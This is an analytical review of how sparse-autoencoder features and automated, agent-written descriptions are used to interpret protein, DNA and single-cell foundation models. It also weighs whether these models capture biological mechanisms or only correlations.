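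One feature, f/19746, responds to prophages. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, and a prophage is phage DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome, where it can remain for many generations and slowly decay. In the genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the feature was active on annotated prophages, including decayed ones, and in some regions not annotated as prophages. In those regions, the researchers found genes for integrases and invertases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA and are often associated with prophages.

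The feature also responded to parts of CRISPR arrays, stretches of DNA that bacteria use as a memory of past infections. An array consists of one short sequence repeated many times, with the repeats separated by "spacers", most of which the bacterium copied from phages. The feature was active on the spacers, so it could have been recognising either phage DNA or the arrangement of the array.

Anthropic describes a test of this in which researchers scrambled the spacers and the feature stayed active. When they scrambled the repeats instead, the activity disappeared. Anthropic gives this result twice, but also writes that the feature responds to spacers only when they keep their phage-derived sequences, which can't be right if scrambled spacers still activate it.

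If the version with the scrambling results is correct, the feature responds to any sequence between CRISPR repeats. Anthropic concludes that the model learned the functional relationship between phages and bacterial immunity. The results fit a more modest explanation equally well. Spacers usually come from phages, so treating the sequence between repeats as phage-like may help the model predict its letters, even if the model represents nothing about immunity. If the other version is correct, the feature responds to phage DNA wherever it occurs. Biologists already knew where spacers come from, so under either version the new finding was that a model had linked spacers to phages from DNA alone.

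### The prophage feature in other genomes

A feature that works well in *E. coli* might not work in less familiar bacteria. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LAMBDA* as part of a benchmark for DNA models. They collected 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, in which experts had marked 386 prophages, and ran f/19746 over all of them. In some genomes it was active only in the prophages. In others it gave a noisy signal throughout or responded to scattered regions unrelated to prophages.

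They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing:

```
MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))
```

TP and FP are the numbers of stretches of DNA correctly and wrongly flagged as prophage, and TN and FN are the numbers correctly and wrongly left unflagged. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 stretches are prophage and a detector flags 50 stretches, 33 of them correctly. Its MCC is (33 × 933 − 17 × 17) / 47,500, or about 0.64.

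With the signal smoothed and neighbouring hits merged, the feature had an average MCC of 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations to tell phage from bacterial DNA reached 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool that uses known phage genes, reached 0.794.

The gap between the feature and the classifier is small for an autoencoder trained without prophage labels. Peng and colleagues would also predict this gap, since detecting prophages means acting on a known concept. The noise is a bigger problem for discovery because, when the feature is active in many places in a genome, a researcher can't easily tell an unknown prophage from a false alarm. An undescribed kind of element would be even harder to identify.

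Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or it may spread its information about prophages over several features, of which f/19746 is only one. The second explanation would be a problem for researchers who want to discover biology from single features. If the model spreads even a well-known element over several features, they might have to combine several features to detect an unknown element.

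The benchmark also shows how much checking a model's predictions need before they count as findings. Lindsey and colleagues pooled the predictions of 17 models, without relying on f/19746 in particular, and found 305 candidate regions outside the experts' annotations. They checked each one by hand and judged only 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had a weak phage signal, belonged to other kinds of mobile DNA, or were probably not phages. One of the best candidates, in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*, contained eight genes for the phage's head and DNA packaging and ten for its tail. So the models found prophages that the experts had missed, but the reviewers could confirm them only because they knew what phage genes look like.

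### Comparing features with laboratory outcomes

Adams et al. set out to avoid the database altogether. They objected that matching features to known concepts might overlook novel ones, and used measured properties of proteins instead. They trained top-k autoencoders on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, using a million protein sequences. For each protein, they averaged every feature's activation over the length of the chain and fitted a linear probe to the averages:

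```
score = w_1 z̄_1 + w_2 z̄_2 + … + w_M z̄_M + b
```

Here z̄_i is the average activation of feature i. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w so that the scores predict the outcome. For a yes-or-no property, a standard function turns the score into a probability. The researchers then looked at the features with the largest weights. They kept similar proteins from appearing in both the training and test data, so the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising close relatives. Its predictions were about as good as those of a probe on ESM-2's own activations.

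The most convincing result concerns a mechanism that biologists already knew. Many proteins enter the cell's nucleus because they carry a tag rich in the amino acids lysine and arginine. Some tags have two parts, separated by a linker of ten to twelve amino acids. The probe's training data recorded only where each protein ends up, yet the features with the largest weights for "nucleus" responded to these tags, and one of them picked out both ends of the two-part version. Adams et al. argue that if nobody had known about the tags, the probe would have supplied a strong hypothesis about them. That seems right. Although the tags were already known, the result bears directly on whether the method could discover something new. Adams et al. add that many variants of the tag are still unknown, and that the same features might help to find them.

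In other tasks, the probe found features that were less like mechanisms. The features that best predicted resistance to heat mostly reflected simple amino acid counts, such as how little glutamine a protein contains. The best early-layer feature for predicting disordered regions, the parts of a protein without a fixed shape, responded to the beginning of the chain. Many proteins are disordered there, so the feature predicts disorder without detecting it. Adams et al. could dismiss it as a spurious correlation because they already understood disorder.

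The CHO task came closer to a problem that biologists have not solved, because these hamster cells fail to produce some proteins for reasons that are often unclear. The data recorded success or failure for 2,165 human proteins. The two features that best predicted success responded to long motifs at the ends of the protein chain. The feature that best predicted failure responded to a binding site for ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. The researchers suggest that proteins with this site might disrupt the host cell's metabolism.

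None of this requires a new concept, because ATP-binding sites are already familiar and only their role in failed production would be new. Similarly, the features for heat-resistant nanobodies in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* point to ordinary amino acids whose stabilising effect nobody had described. A laboratory could test both hypotheses. In the CHO case, it could check whether a mutation that stops a failing protein from binding ATP restores its production.

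### Features from images of cells

All of these examples come from sequences, which biologists have studied for decades. Microscope images of cells are a harder test because people have far fewer names for what they show. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) raise the worry that researchers might be able to extract features only in fields they already understand. They studied models trained to fill in hidden patches of cell images, without any text or labels. Many of the images showed cells with a gene switched off, and they tested whether features captured the resulting changes.

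An ordinary top-k autoencoder did poorly, with 7,640 of its 8,192 features almost never active. Donhauser and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations using images of untreated cells, so that everyday variation, such as the stages of cell division, would not take up most of the dictionary. They also replaced the encoder with a 20-round search. In each round, the program picks the five directions that best fit the activation, subtracts their contribution, and continues with the remainder, so later rounds can pick up fainter patterns. After both changes, only 341 features were inactive.

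The researchers tested whether the features were meaningful by calculating how much more often each one was active in images with a given label than in other images. For groups of related genes, more than 100 features had a difference of at least 0.1. Many of these associations may be weak, because a feature active in 15 percent of the images for one gene group and 5 percent of the rest would just meet that threshold. Some strongly associated features tracked the experimental batch, and others responded to dead cells or light leaks. Researchers who find an unexplained feature in a dictionary like this should therefore consider such artifacts before new biology.

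The clearest example involved genes whose proteins hold neighbouring cells together. When these genes are switched off, cells become small, round and isolated, but a few always escape the treatment and keep their usual spread-out shape. Donhauser and colleagues mapped where in each image the corresponding feature fitted best. An expert had sorted 124 cells in five images by eye and judged 31 of them unaffected. The map was dark at 27 of those 31, meaning that the feature didn't respond to them, although the model had no information about which individual cells had escaped. The map showed bright rings around the affected cells, apparently where part of the cell's skeleton should have been.

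So the approach can find something that an expert can see and check, even when the model learns from images without text. The experts could check it because they knew what the glue proteins do. The learned features were almost as good at telling gene treatments apart as 964 measurements that specialists had designed by hand for such images, and both tended to do well on the same treatments (the correlation was 0.71). This agreement is reassuring about the method, but it also means that the features mostly recovered distinctions that the specialists' measurements could already make. On subtler changes, the features lost a good part of the information in the model's activations, and the researchers call the features "clearly incomplete".

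### Candidates for a missing concept

Two of these studies report features that might represent something biology has no concept for. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou report recovering "potentially new protein motifs" along with known biology. Adams et al. found many of the CHO features hard to interpret, and Anthropic takes such features as a hint of uncharacterised mechanisms. Neither Adams et al. nor Anthropic shows that any specific CHO feature has no ordinary explanation. Supporters also cite a possible biomarker for Alzheimer's disease and a tree of life inside Evo 2, but both findings concern quantities that biologists could already describe.

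A more specific candidate comes from predicting where in the cell a protein ends up. Feature 3154 in layer 28 helps to predict that a protein sits in a membrane, and it responds mainly to long runs of the amino acid alanine. The function of these runs is unclear. Besides an undiscovered mechanism, Adams et al. mention biased training data and flaws in the autoencoder or ESM-2 as possible explanations. It is also possible that runs of alanine, which is mildly water-repellent and readily forms helices, simply look a little like the helices that cross membranes.

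We shouldn't expect a long list of confirmed cases, because once somebody works out what an unfamiliar feature represents, biology has a concept for it, and the feature starts to look like those that matched known biology from the start. A feature should count as revealing unknown biology if the concept didn't exist before the feature led someone to it. None of these studies has a confirmed example by that standard, but the alanine feature is specific enough to test. A biologist could lengthen, shorten or remove the alanine runs in a few proteins and see whether the proteins still reach the membrane.

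## The view that automated interpretation can close the gap

Biohub trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of the 80 layers of its largest ESMC model. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, for a total of about 1.3 million. At 15 minutes per feature, a biologist would need about two working years to interpret a single layer and more than 160 to interpret all of them. Tsui and colleagues interpreted their circuits by hand, but nobody could cover a model of this size that way. Supporters of automated interpretation want language models to write the feature descriptions so that experts are free to check the interesting ones.

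Besides saving time, automated interpretation is meant to help with features that span several specialties. A single feature may respond to proteins from plants, viruses and soil bacteria, and no biologist knows the literature on all of them. *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of Biohub's work by the website Neurohive, describes feature 6716 in ESMC, which responds to the "nucleophilic elbow", a sharp turn that holds the reactive amino acid of many enzymes in position. The feature was active there in 75 of 99 relevant enzymes, which had 25 different overall shapes between them. A specialist in one of these enzyme families might never see the others. Scoring the feature against one family at a time would also work badly, because most of its active positions would lie outside any given family. A describer given all of the proteins together could identify what they have in common.

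A describer can also write descriptions that are not on a list. *InterPLM*'s matching procedure could only leave the invented "latch" feature unlabelled or call it copper-binding, but a describer might write "short turn with a glycine at a fixed place, often but not always in copper-binding domains". This is more accurate than "copper-binding" and more useful than no label. It leaves out what latches do, and whether a describer could ever supply that from published knowledge is a separate question.

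### How a description gets written and scored

Most automated interpretation follows a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for neurons in language models. Adapted to proteins, it has five steps:

1. A program runs many proteins through the model and collects those that activate the feature most strongly, often with some weaker examples for contrast.
2. The describer receives these examples, along with any facts the researchers supply about the proteins, and writes a description of what the feature responds to.
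3. A second language model, the simulator, receives the description and some new proteins. It predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each one without seeing the actual activations.
4. The program scores the description by how well the predictions agree with the actual activations.
5. The describer revises the description in light of the errors, or writes several versions so that the program can keep the best.

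A common score is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations and about 0 when they are unrelated:

```
r = Σ(a_i − ā)(p_i − p̄) / √( Σ(a_i − ā)² × Σ(p_i − p̄)² )
```

Here a_i is the feature's actual activation on protein i, p_i is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose the describer has proposed two descriptions of the latch feature, and the simulator uses each to predict activations on four new proteins.

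| New protein | Actual activation | Predicted from "copper-binding domain" | Predicted from "turn with a fixed glycine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch inside a copper domain | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Latch somewhere else | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Copper domain without a latch | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The second description scores clearly higher. But if the test had included only the first and last proteins, both descriptions would have scored a perfect 1, so the result depends heavily on which proteins are tested.

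These predictions matter more for biological models than for language models, because anyone can read the sentences that activate a language model's feature and judge whether a description fits them. *AI for Biologists* compares learning biology from data to deciphering an extinct language, where no living speaker can confirm the grammar. A description of a protein feature may sound plausible to a biologist but be wrong, and one way to test it is to use it to predict the feature's activations on new proteins.

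*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) applied the procedure to individual neurons in ESM-2. The researchers had a language model propose several descriptions of each neuron and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the neuron's activations. They then used these labels to generate proteins. A language model picked neurons whose labels suited a request in ordinary language, and the researchers intervened on those neurons. The resulting sequences converged on the requested characteristics, such as molecular weight and how strongly a protein repels water.

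This is a useful check, because increasing the activity of wrongly labelled neurons should not produce the requested property. However, weight and water repellence follow directly from which amino acids a protein contains, so success with them is only weak evidence that labels for more complex functions are correct. Neurons are also hard to label, since *InterPLM* found few that matched a single concept.

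### Giving the describer more evidence

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou supplemented their database matching by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions of features. They present this as a way to interpret features that don't fit existing annotations. The three glycosyltransferase features are an example of what such descriptions can add.

In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also used Claude, and compared features with terms from the Gene Ontology. They asked Claude to identify which known properties of proteins, such as family or molecular function, went with each feature, and to describe the result in plain English. According to MIT News, the features most often represented protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes. Gujral thinks people could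 learn new biology from models "when the models get a lot more powerful".

A describer that sees only database entries will have trouble when the entries are incomplete. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) therefore matched features against more than 20 annotation sources, compared the 3D structures of the regions where each feature was active, and had a language model write descriptions. If a feature is consistently active in regions of the same shape, that is evidence of a real pattern, even if the database has no name for it.

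The structural comparison also made it possible to correct databases automatically. Silberg and colleagues identified at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by how they fold. Like the missing Nudix annotation, these omit known biology, but the pipeline searches for them systematically.

Silberg and colleagues then tried the features on unannotated metagenomic proteins, which researchers know only from DNA collected in places such as soil or seawater. Of the 10,240 features, 615 (6 percent) picked out consistently similar structures in these proteins, which let the researchers match at least 8,077 of the proteins to characterised ones. These matches give biologists a starting point for studying the proteins, but most features did not pass this structural test.

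### Describing features by shape

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, relied even less on names. They point out that descriptions from language models depend on existing literature about the proteins that activate a feature. A protein's shape can be measured without it, so they tested whether shape alone could predict where a feature is active.

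For each position in a protein, they took the 21 amino acids centred on it and traced the chain's path through the structure predicted by the program AlphaFold. They summarised this stretch in 44 numbers, most of which describe its geometry, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists and how close it comes to other parts of the protein. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether a given feature was active at that position.

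To rule out chance, the researchers shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times and checked whether the classifier did better on the real positions than on the shuffled ones. They counted a feature as annotated if it passed this test after correcting for the number of features. They tested three other sources of information in the same way: database annotations, short sequence patterns, and position along the chain.

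| Share of features annotated | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database annotation of individual positions | 42% | 61% | 68% |
| Sequence pattern | 69% | 78% | 77% |
| Position along the chain | 62% | 79% | 71% |
| Local geometry | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| Any method | 87% | 94% | 95% |

These figures are much higher than the 25 percent of features that *InterPLM* matched in its best layer, with the same ESM-2 model and dictionary size, but much of the difference probably comes from a looser standard. *InterPLM* required an F1 above 0.5, whereas here a feature counts as annotated if the prediction is reliably better than chance, even when it is poor. Chance is a very low bar because features are active at only about 1 percent of positions. Setlur and colleagues also distinguish significance from predictive strength. The 44 numbers also include some information about amino acid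 composition, so the geometry row isn't purely about shape.

Still, unlike database matching, geometry can separate features that share a database label, as with the three *InterPLM* features that all received the name of one type of beta barrel. It could also flag the latch feature as responding to a consistent shape before anyone had described latches. But a biologist couldn't use a classifier's rule over 44 numbers as an explanation until a person or a language model put it into words.

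Setlur and colleagues also checked some of their annotations by intervening on the model. ESM-2's activations can be used to predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds. When the researchers switched off features with geometric annotations, these predictions shifted in the direction the annotations suggested. This is better evidence than the coverage figures that the model uses the geometry, though it concerns predicted contacts rather than measured ones.

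### A description for every feature in ESMC

Biohub's work on ESMC is the largest attempt at automated interpretation in biology so far. Most of it concerns a single dictionary of 16,384 features from layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter model. Biohub chose this layer, about three quarters of the way through the model, because activations at that depth tend to be useful for many tasks. A team of AI agents described every feature in this dictionary. Biohub's other ESMC dictionaries have no such descriptions.

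Salvatore Candido and colleagues present the work in a preprint, and Yoo's slides of the same title, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, outline how the agents operated. The agents used the language model GPT-5 and received the Swiss-Prot proteins that activated a feature most strongly, along with the proteins' functional annotations and secondary structure (which parts of the chain form helices or strands). They proposed a description, tested it on other proteins, and repeated the cycle. Biohub split the data several ways and held some back, so that a description had to work on proteins the agents had not used to write it.

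According to Neurohive, the agents worked from about 195,000 annotated Swiss-Prot proteins. *A world model of protein biology*, the documentation Biohub released with the model, describes the result as a pipeline that "maps features onto known biology from protein databases". The agents therefore had much richer evidence than a list of 433 concepts, but nearly all of it came from proteins that biologists had already studied.

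Biohub published the descriptions in a table, *ESMC SAE Features*. Each entry summarises a feature's concept, explains where in a protein the feature is active, and lists typical protein families. According to the first entry, feature 0 responds to the Nudix box, the motif whose annotation was missing from B2GFH1, and more weakly to similar acidic motifs in other magnesium-binding enzymes. A simple database match would have left out these weaker responses.

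The entry for feature 7 is even more specific. Many long proteins contain coiled coils, in which helices wind around each other in a pattern that repeats every seven amino acids. The agents described the feature as marking one position in this repeat, on the side that faces the surrounding water. An obvious check is whether the activations peak at every seventh amino acid.

Other entries are too broad to be much use. The agents described feature 14 as marking a protein's "principal functional region", which could be the core of a folded domain or a short binding motif in a disordered stretch. Almost any protein has a part that fits this description. The entry for feature 9 combines collagen repeats, membrane-spanning helices, and stretches rich in proline or glycine. That feature is active in about 51 million of the 208 million proteins in UniRef90, a large sequence database. Either the feature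 mixes several concepts or the agents missed what the proteins have in common.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists how many features the agents put in each of 11 categories.

| Category | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Structural motifs | 3,096 | 18.9% |
| Ligand-binding sites | 2,984 | 18.2% |
| Domains | 2,254 | 13.8% |
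| Membrane association | 1,938 | 11.8% |
| Disorder | 1,431 | 8.7% |
| Catalytic function | 1,189 | 7.3% |
| Interaction sites | 1,003 | 6.1% |
| Compositional bias | 967 | 5.9% |
| Chemical modifications after synthesis | 698 | 4.3% |
| Repeats | 284 | 1.7% |
| Sequence motifs | 269 | 1.6% |
| All other categories | 271 | 1.7% |

The spread is plausible for a model of proteins, but assigning a feature to a category is a weaker claim than describing it. The label "disorder" means only that the feature responds to flexible stretches. It doesn't explain why the model distinguishes more than 1,400 kinds of them.

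Biohub does not say on the table's data card whether an agent could answer "unknown". Every feature has a description, but the shortest summary is ten characters long and at least one entry lists no typical protein families, so the agents may have found little to write in a few cases. Even if all 271 features outside the 11 categories were failures, they would make up less than 2 percent of the dictionary, whereas 75 percent of features in *InterPLM*'s best layer went unmatched. This difference can't be used to measure progress, because a language model asked for a description will usually produce one.

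For most features, the table gives an activation threshold above which users can rely on the description. It has no column for how well each description predicted activations on the held-back proteins, so users can't tell from the table whether feature 7's description did better than feature 14's. Biohub warns that descriptions may miss nuances, especially for features with a complex meaning or few activations in Swiss-Prot.

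Feature 1 illustrates the second problem. The agents described it as responding mainly to flexible segments of secreted and cell-surface proteins, along with a minority of lipid-binding proteins from animals. Its five strongest activations in UniRef90 are all above 18, but in the part of Swiss-Prot that Biohub lists, the strongest is 12.9 and the fifth is about 7.5. The proteins that activate it most strongly are therefore not among the well-annotated ones, and they may share something that the agents had no chance to see.

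### Using the descriptions on uncharacterised proteins

Biohub also computed the features for the ESM Atlas, a much larger set of 6.8 billion protein sequences. Of these, 5.6 billion come from metagenomic samples and 1.1 billion have predicted structures. The feature descriptions are based on about one protein for every 35,000 in the Atlas. If the descriptions also hold for the rest, they would give a first account of a very large number of proteins that nobody has studied.

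The Atlas groups proteins by the features they share instead of by their sequences. Neurohive describes the measure as the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two proteins have in common divided by the number that at least one of them has. For example, if two proteins have 80 active features each and share 60, their similarity is 60 / (80 + 80 − 60) = 0.6, the threshold Biohub used. The grouping produced 230 million clusters, 7.7 million of which have more than 50 members. The measure was better than comparing sequences or structures at finding enzymes with the same function, particularly when less than 40 percent of two proteins' amino acids were identical.

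A biologist with an unfamiliar protein can look up its neighbours in the Atlas and read the descriptions of the features they share. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Candido said that if an agent receives the descriptions of the features active in an uncharacterised protein, the combination "can make pretty good hypotheses / predictions of the protein's function". He called the results great but gave no figures, and said the paper doesn't go into them.

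Candido's most specific example was TMEM65, a membrane protein linked to mitochondrial disease. The Atlas showed similarities between TMEM65 and proteins that carry ions in and out of compartments within the cell. Candido said experiments have since shown that TMEM65 exchanges sodium and calcium. This is a good result for the Atlas because it is close to what the similarities suggested. It is weaker evidence for the claim about agents, because Candido attributed the finding to an analysis in the Atlas and didn't mention an agent that had reasoned from descriptions. One success also doesn't show how many other suggestions were wrong.

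Hu and colleagues provide more systematic evidence, though it concerns the features and not their descriptions. They collected 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 classes and trained a simple classifier to predict an enzyme's class from its ESMC features. Given only the list of active features, the classifier was right 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.5 percent for BLASTp, the standard tool for finding similar sequences. When the classifier also received the strength of each feature, it reached 85.6 percent. For the 123 of 974 test enzymes for which BLASTp found no relative, the classifier's top five guesses included the correct class 62.1 percent of the time.

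In a harder test, the researchers removed an entire class from the training data and tried to predict which of seven broad types its enzymes belonged to. Predictions from the features were correct 47.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.6 percent for a method based on three-letter sequence fragments and about 14 percent for guessing. So the features carry some information about enzymes unlike any in the training data, as Candido's claim would require.

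However, the classifier used only the numbers, so it would have scored the same if every description had been blank. Hu and colleagues consulted the descriptions afterwards to explain which features had mattered, and found that those features made sense. For example, the top feature for one group of enzymes was a fold that binds the electron carriers those enzymes use. This is encouraging, but the enzymes came from Swiss-Prot, which also supplied the evidence for the descriptions. To test Candido's claim directly, researchers could hide what biologists know about some proteins, give one agent only the feature descriptions and another the results of a sequence search, and compare their guesses.

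Goodfire's EVEE takes a similar step with DNA. It turns Evo 2 features into written explanations of genetic variants, which are places where one person's DNA differs from another's. An explanation can be more useful to a geneticist than just a prediction that a variant is harmful, because it suggests what to check. But it depends on the labels of the features behind it, so one wrong label could affect the explanations of many variants.

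### Agents that test their own descriptions

The agents that described ESMC's features tested their ideas on existing proteins. A more ambitious approach is to let the agent design new inputs that would distinguish between competing descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents such a system for language models that work with text. For each candidate description, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs all 24 through the model, scores the description on seven measures, and revises it where it scored worst.

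One feature's initial description was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, the agent concluded that the feature responded to informal French, which happened to appear in texts about technology. The initial description was wrong in the same way as the label "copper-binding" for the latch feature, and the control prompts exposed the error. For another feature, no single description was clearly best, so the agent reported that the feature appeared to have several meanings. An agent that could report several meanings might have described ESMC's feature 9 better.

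The overall results are harder to interpret. A revised description ranked first for 64, 79 or 83 percent of features, depending on which language model served as the agent. But the original description competed against up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 percent of the time by chance. The agent also chose its revisions using the same measures that were used for the final ranking. The French example is better evidence than these percentages that testing can improve a description.

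Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did not try the system on a biological model, but the method should also work on proteins. To test the explanation "copper-binding domain" against "turn with a fixed glycine", an agent could replace the glycine in a hundred latches and leave the copper-binding amino acids alone, then do the reverse. Tsui and colleagues did something similar by hand when they replaced the tryptophan in GB1. These tests are easy to run because they only require running the model on altered sequences. They can show which amino acids a feature responds to, but finding out what a latch does in a cell would still take a laboratory experiment.

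## The view that the models hold correlations rather than hidden mechanisms

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) doubt that the models contain undescribed biology. The other views take this for granted and mostly concern how well people or machines can read a model. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf argue that the bottleneck is in the models, which often fail to learn the mechanisms behind their data even when they predict the data well. If that is right, better interpretation would find little more, because even the best describer cannot find a feature for latches in a model that never learned about latches. Both the worry about unnamed mechanisms and the hope of discovering them would then be exaggerated.

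Posner and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean a set of things, together with the process that changes them, that can be reused to explain many observations. Gravity and biochemical pathways are examples. A correlation is only a tendency for two things to vary together.

A model can often predict correctly without learning the mechanism. Suppose a protein T switches on two genes, B and C, and nothing else affects them. In undisturbed cells, B and C are always on or off together, so a model can correctly predict C from B every time. Its training penalty would be the same whether B controlled C, C controlled B, or T controlled both. The difference appears only when someone switches B off in the laboratory and C stays on.

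### Predicting orbits without gravity

It is hard to tell whether a biological model has missed a mechanism, because nobody has a full list of mechanisms. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore used planetary motion, where the answer is known. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind ESM-2 and Geneformer, to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

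The researchers then trained the model a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that already used this law should need only a few examples, but this model predicted the forces poorly when given 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system.

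The researchers trained the model further on 10,000 solar systems, then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit its outputs. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was run on the outputs of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

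A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such models instead learn what they need to predict the next step. Vafa and colleagues took a model trained to predict moves and trained it further to output the board. The boards it produced were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The model had kept enough information to choose a legal next move but had lost some other details of the board.

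These tests measure how a model adapts to new tasks, so the activations could still have contained some trace of the force. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked for such traces and found that the outcome depends on how the model receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their model started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the model could use.

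| Past positions available | R² for reading out the force | R² for reading out the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The first row is not very surprising. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's motion roughly follows this rule:

```
next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²
```

A model given only two of a planet's positions has to work out something close to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

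So transformers can represent a mechanism, and the original failure was partly due to the model's design. But the model with the longer context predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour a model that fits an ellipse over one that computes the force. The researchers limited the context to two positions because Newton's equations need only two, and nobody knows the corresponding restriction for a model of a cell.

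### What the single-cell atlas found

In biology, the most detailed evidence for this view comes from Kendiukhov's atlas of features in Geneformer and scGPT. He trained an autoencoder on every layer of both models and found 82,525 working features in Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 in scGPT's 12. He took the Geneformer activations from 2,000 cells of the leukaemia line K562, and the scGPT activations from 3,000 cells from the immune system, kidneys and lungs.

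He first tested how many features matched known biology, judging each feature by its top 20 genes. He compared these genes with five databases covering biological processes, pathways, interactions between proteins, and transcription factors (proteins that turn other genes up or down). In Geneformer, 43,241 features (52.4 percent) matched at least one entry, compared with 7,595 (31.0 percent) in scGPT. Features that were often active together formed 141 groups in Geneformer and 76 in scGPT, with recognisable themes such as immune signalling, metabolism and protein production.

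This is the "organised biological knowledge" of the atlas's title. Genes in the same pathway tend to be active in the same cells, so a model that had learned only which genes are active together, and not how they control each other, would produce many of the same matches.

The second test used measurements from cells in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time with CRISPRi. Kendiukhov selected 100 of these genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database. For each gene, he ran 20 treated cells through Geneformer and looked for features in layer 11 that changed reliably compared with untreated cells. If Geneformer represented regulation, turning down a transcription factor should change features whose top genes include that factor's targets.

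Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, so the model's activations reflect the disturbance. However, the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2 percent, below the 30 percent that Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success.

The autoencoder may have been at fault, because it had been trained on a single type of cell. Kendiukhov therefore trained new autoencoders on a mixture of K562 and the immune, kidney and lung cells, leaving Geneformer unchanged.

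| Cells used to train the autoencoder | Layer | Transcription factors with a matching response |
|---|---|---|
| K562 only | 11 | 3 of 48 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 of 48 |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 of 48 |
| Mixed | 11 | 5 of 48 |
| Mixed | 17 | 1 of 48 |

The five successes in layer 11 included none of the original three, as we would expect if most of the successes were luck. If one factor in twenty passed by chance, two or three out of 48 would pass. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoder.

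The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than he suggests. Only about 2.5 features changed per gene on average, and each has 20 top genes, so usually at most about 50 genes could overlap with a factor's targets. TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real targets. The new autoencoders also had the same design as the old ones, so both could miss regulation that Geneformer spreads over many features, and some features may be artefacts of the autoencoder. It would be useful to check the raw changes in gene expression against TRRUST. If they also matched for only a few factors, the 6.2 percent would be weak evidence about Geneformer. Kendiukhov did not run this test on scGPT, so the negative result applies only to Geneformer.

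### Causes in the model and causes in the cell

The atlas covers how features respond to a change in the cell. In a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov instead switched off the model's features one at a time and measured how the features in later layers changed. He counted a connection if the average change was more than half its standard deviation across 200 cells and went in the same direction in more than 70 percent of them. Four sets of runs on Geneformer and scGPT produced 96,892 connections.

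The study distinguishes two meanings of "cause". Switching off a feature shows that one part of the model affects another, but it doesn't show that the corresponding genes affect each other in a cell.

The connections do follow biological themes. In the main Geneformer run, 52.4 percent of connections between annotated features joined two that shared an annotation, compared with 8.5 percent when Kendiukhov shuffled the annotations. He had chosen the starting features for their rich annotations, but two random selections still gave 21.5 and 26.3 percent, well above chance. The two models also shared 1,142 ordered pairs of biological processes, about ten times as many as expected by chance.

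Such a connection could easily be mistaken for a mechanism. In Geneformer, a first-layer feature for DNA damage affects later-layer features for two steps of cell division. The study compares this to the way damaged DNA halts division in a cell. But switching off the damage feature weakened the division features, so the damage feature had been strengthening them. Co-expression would explain this at least as well, because dividing cells tend to activate genes for DNA repair and division together.

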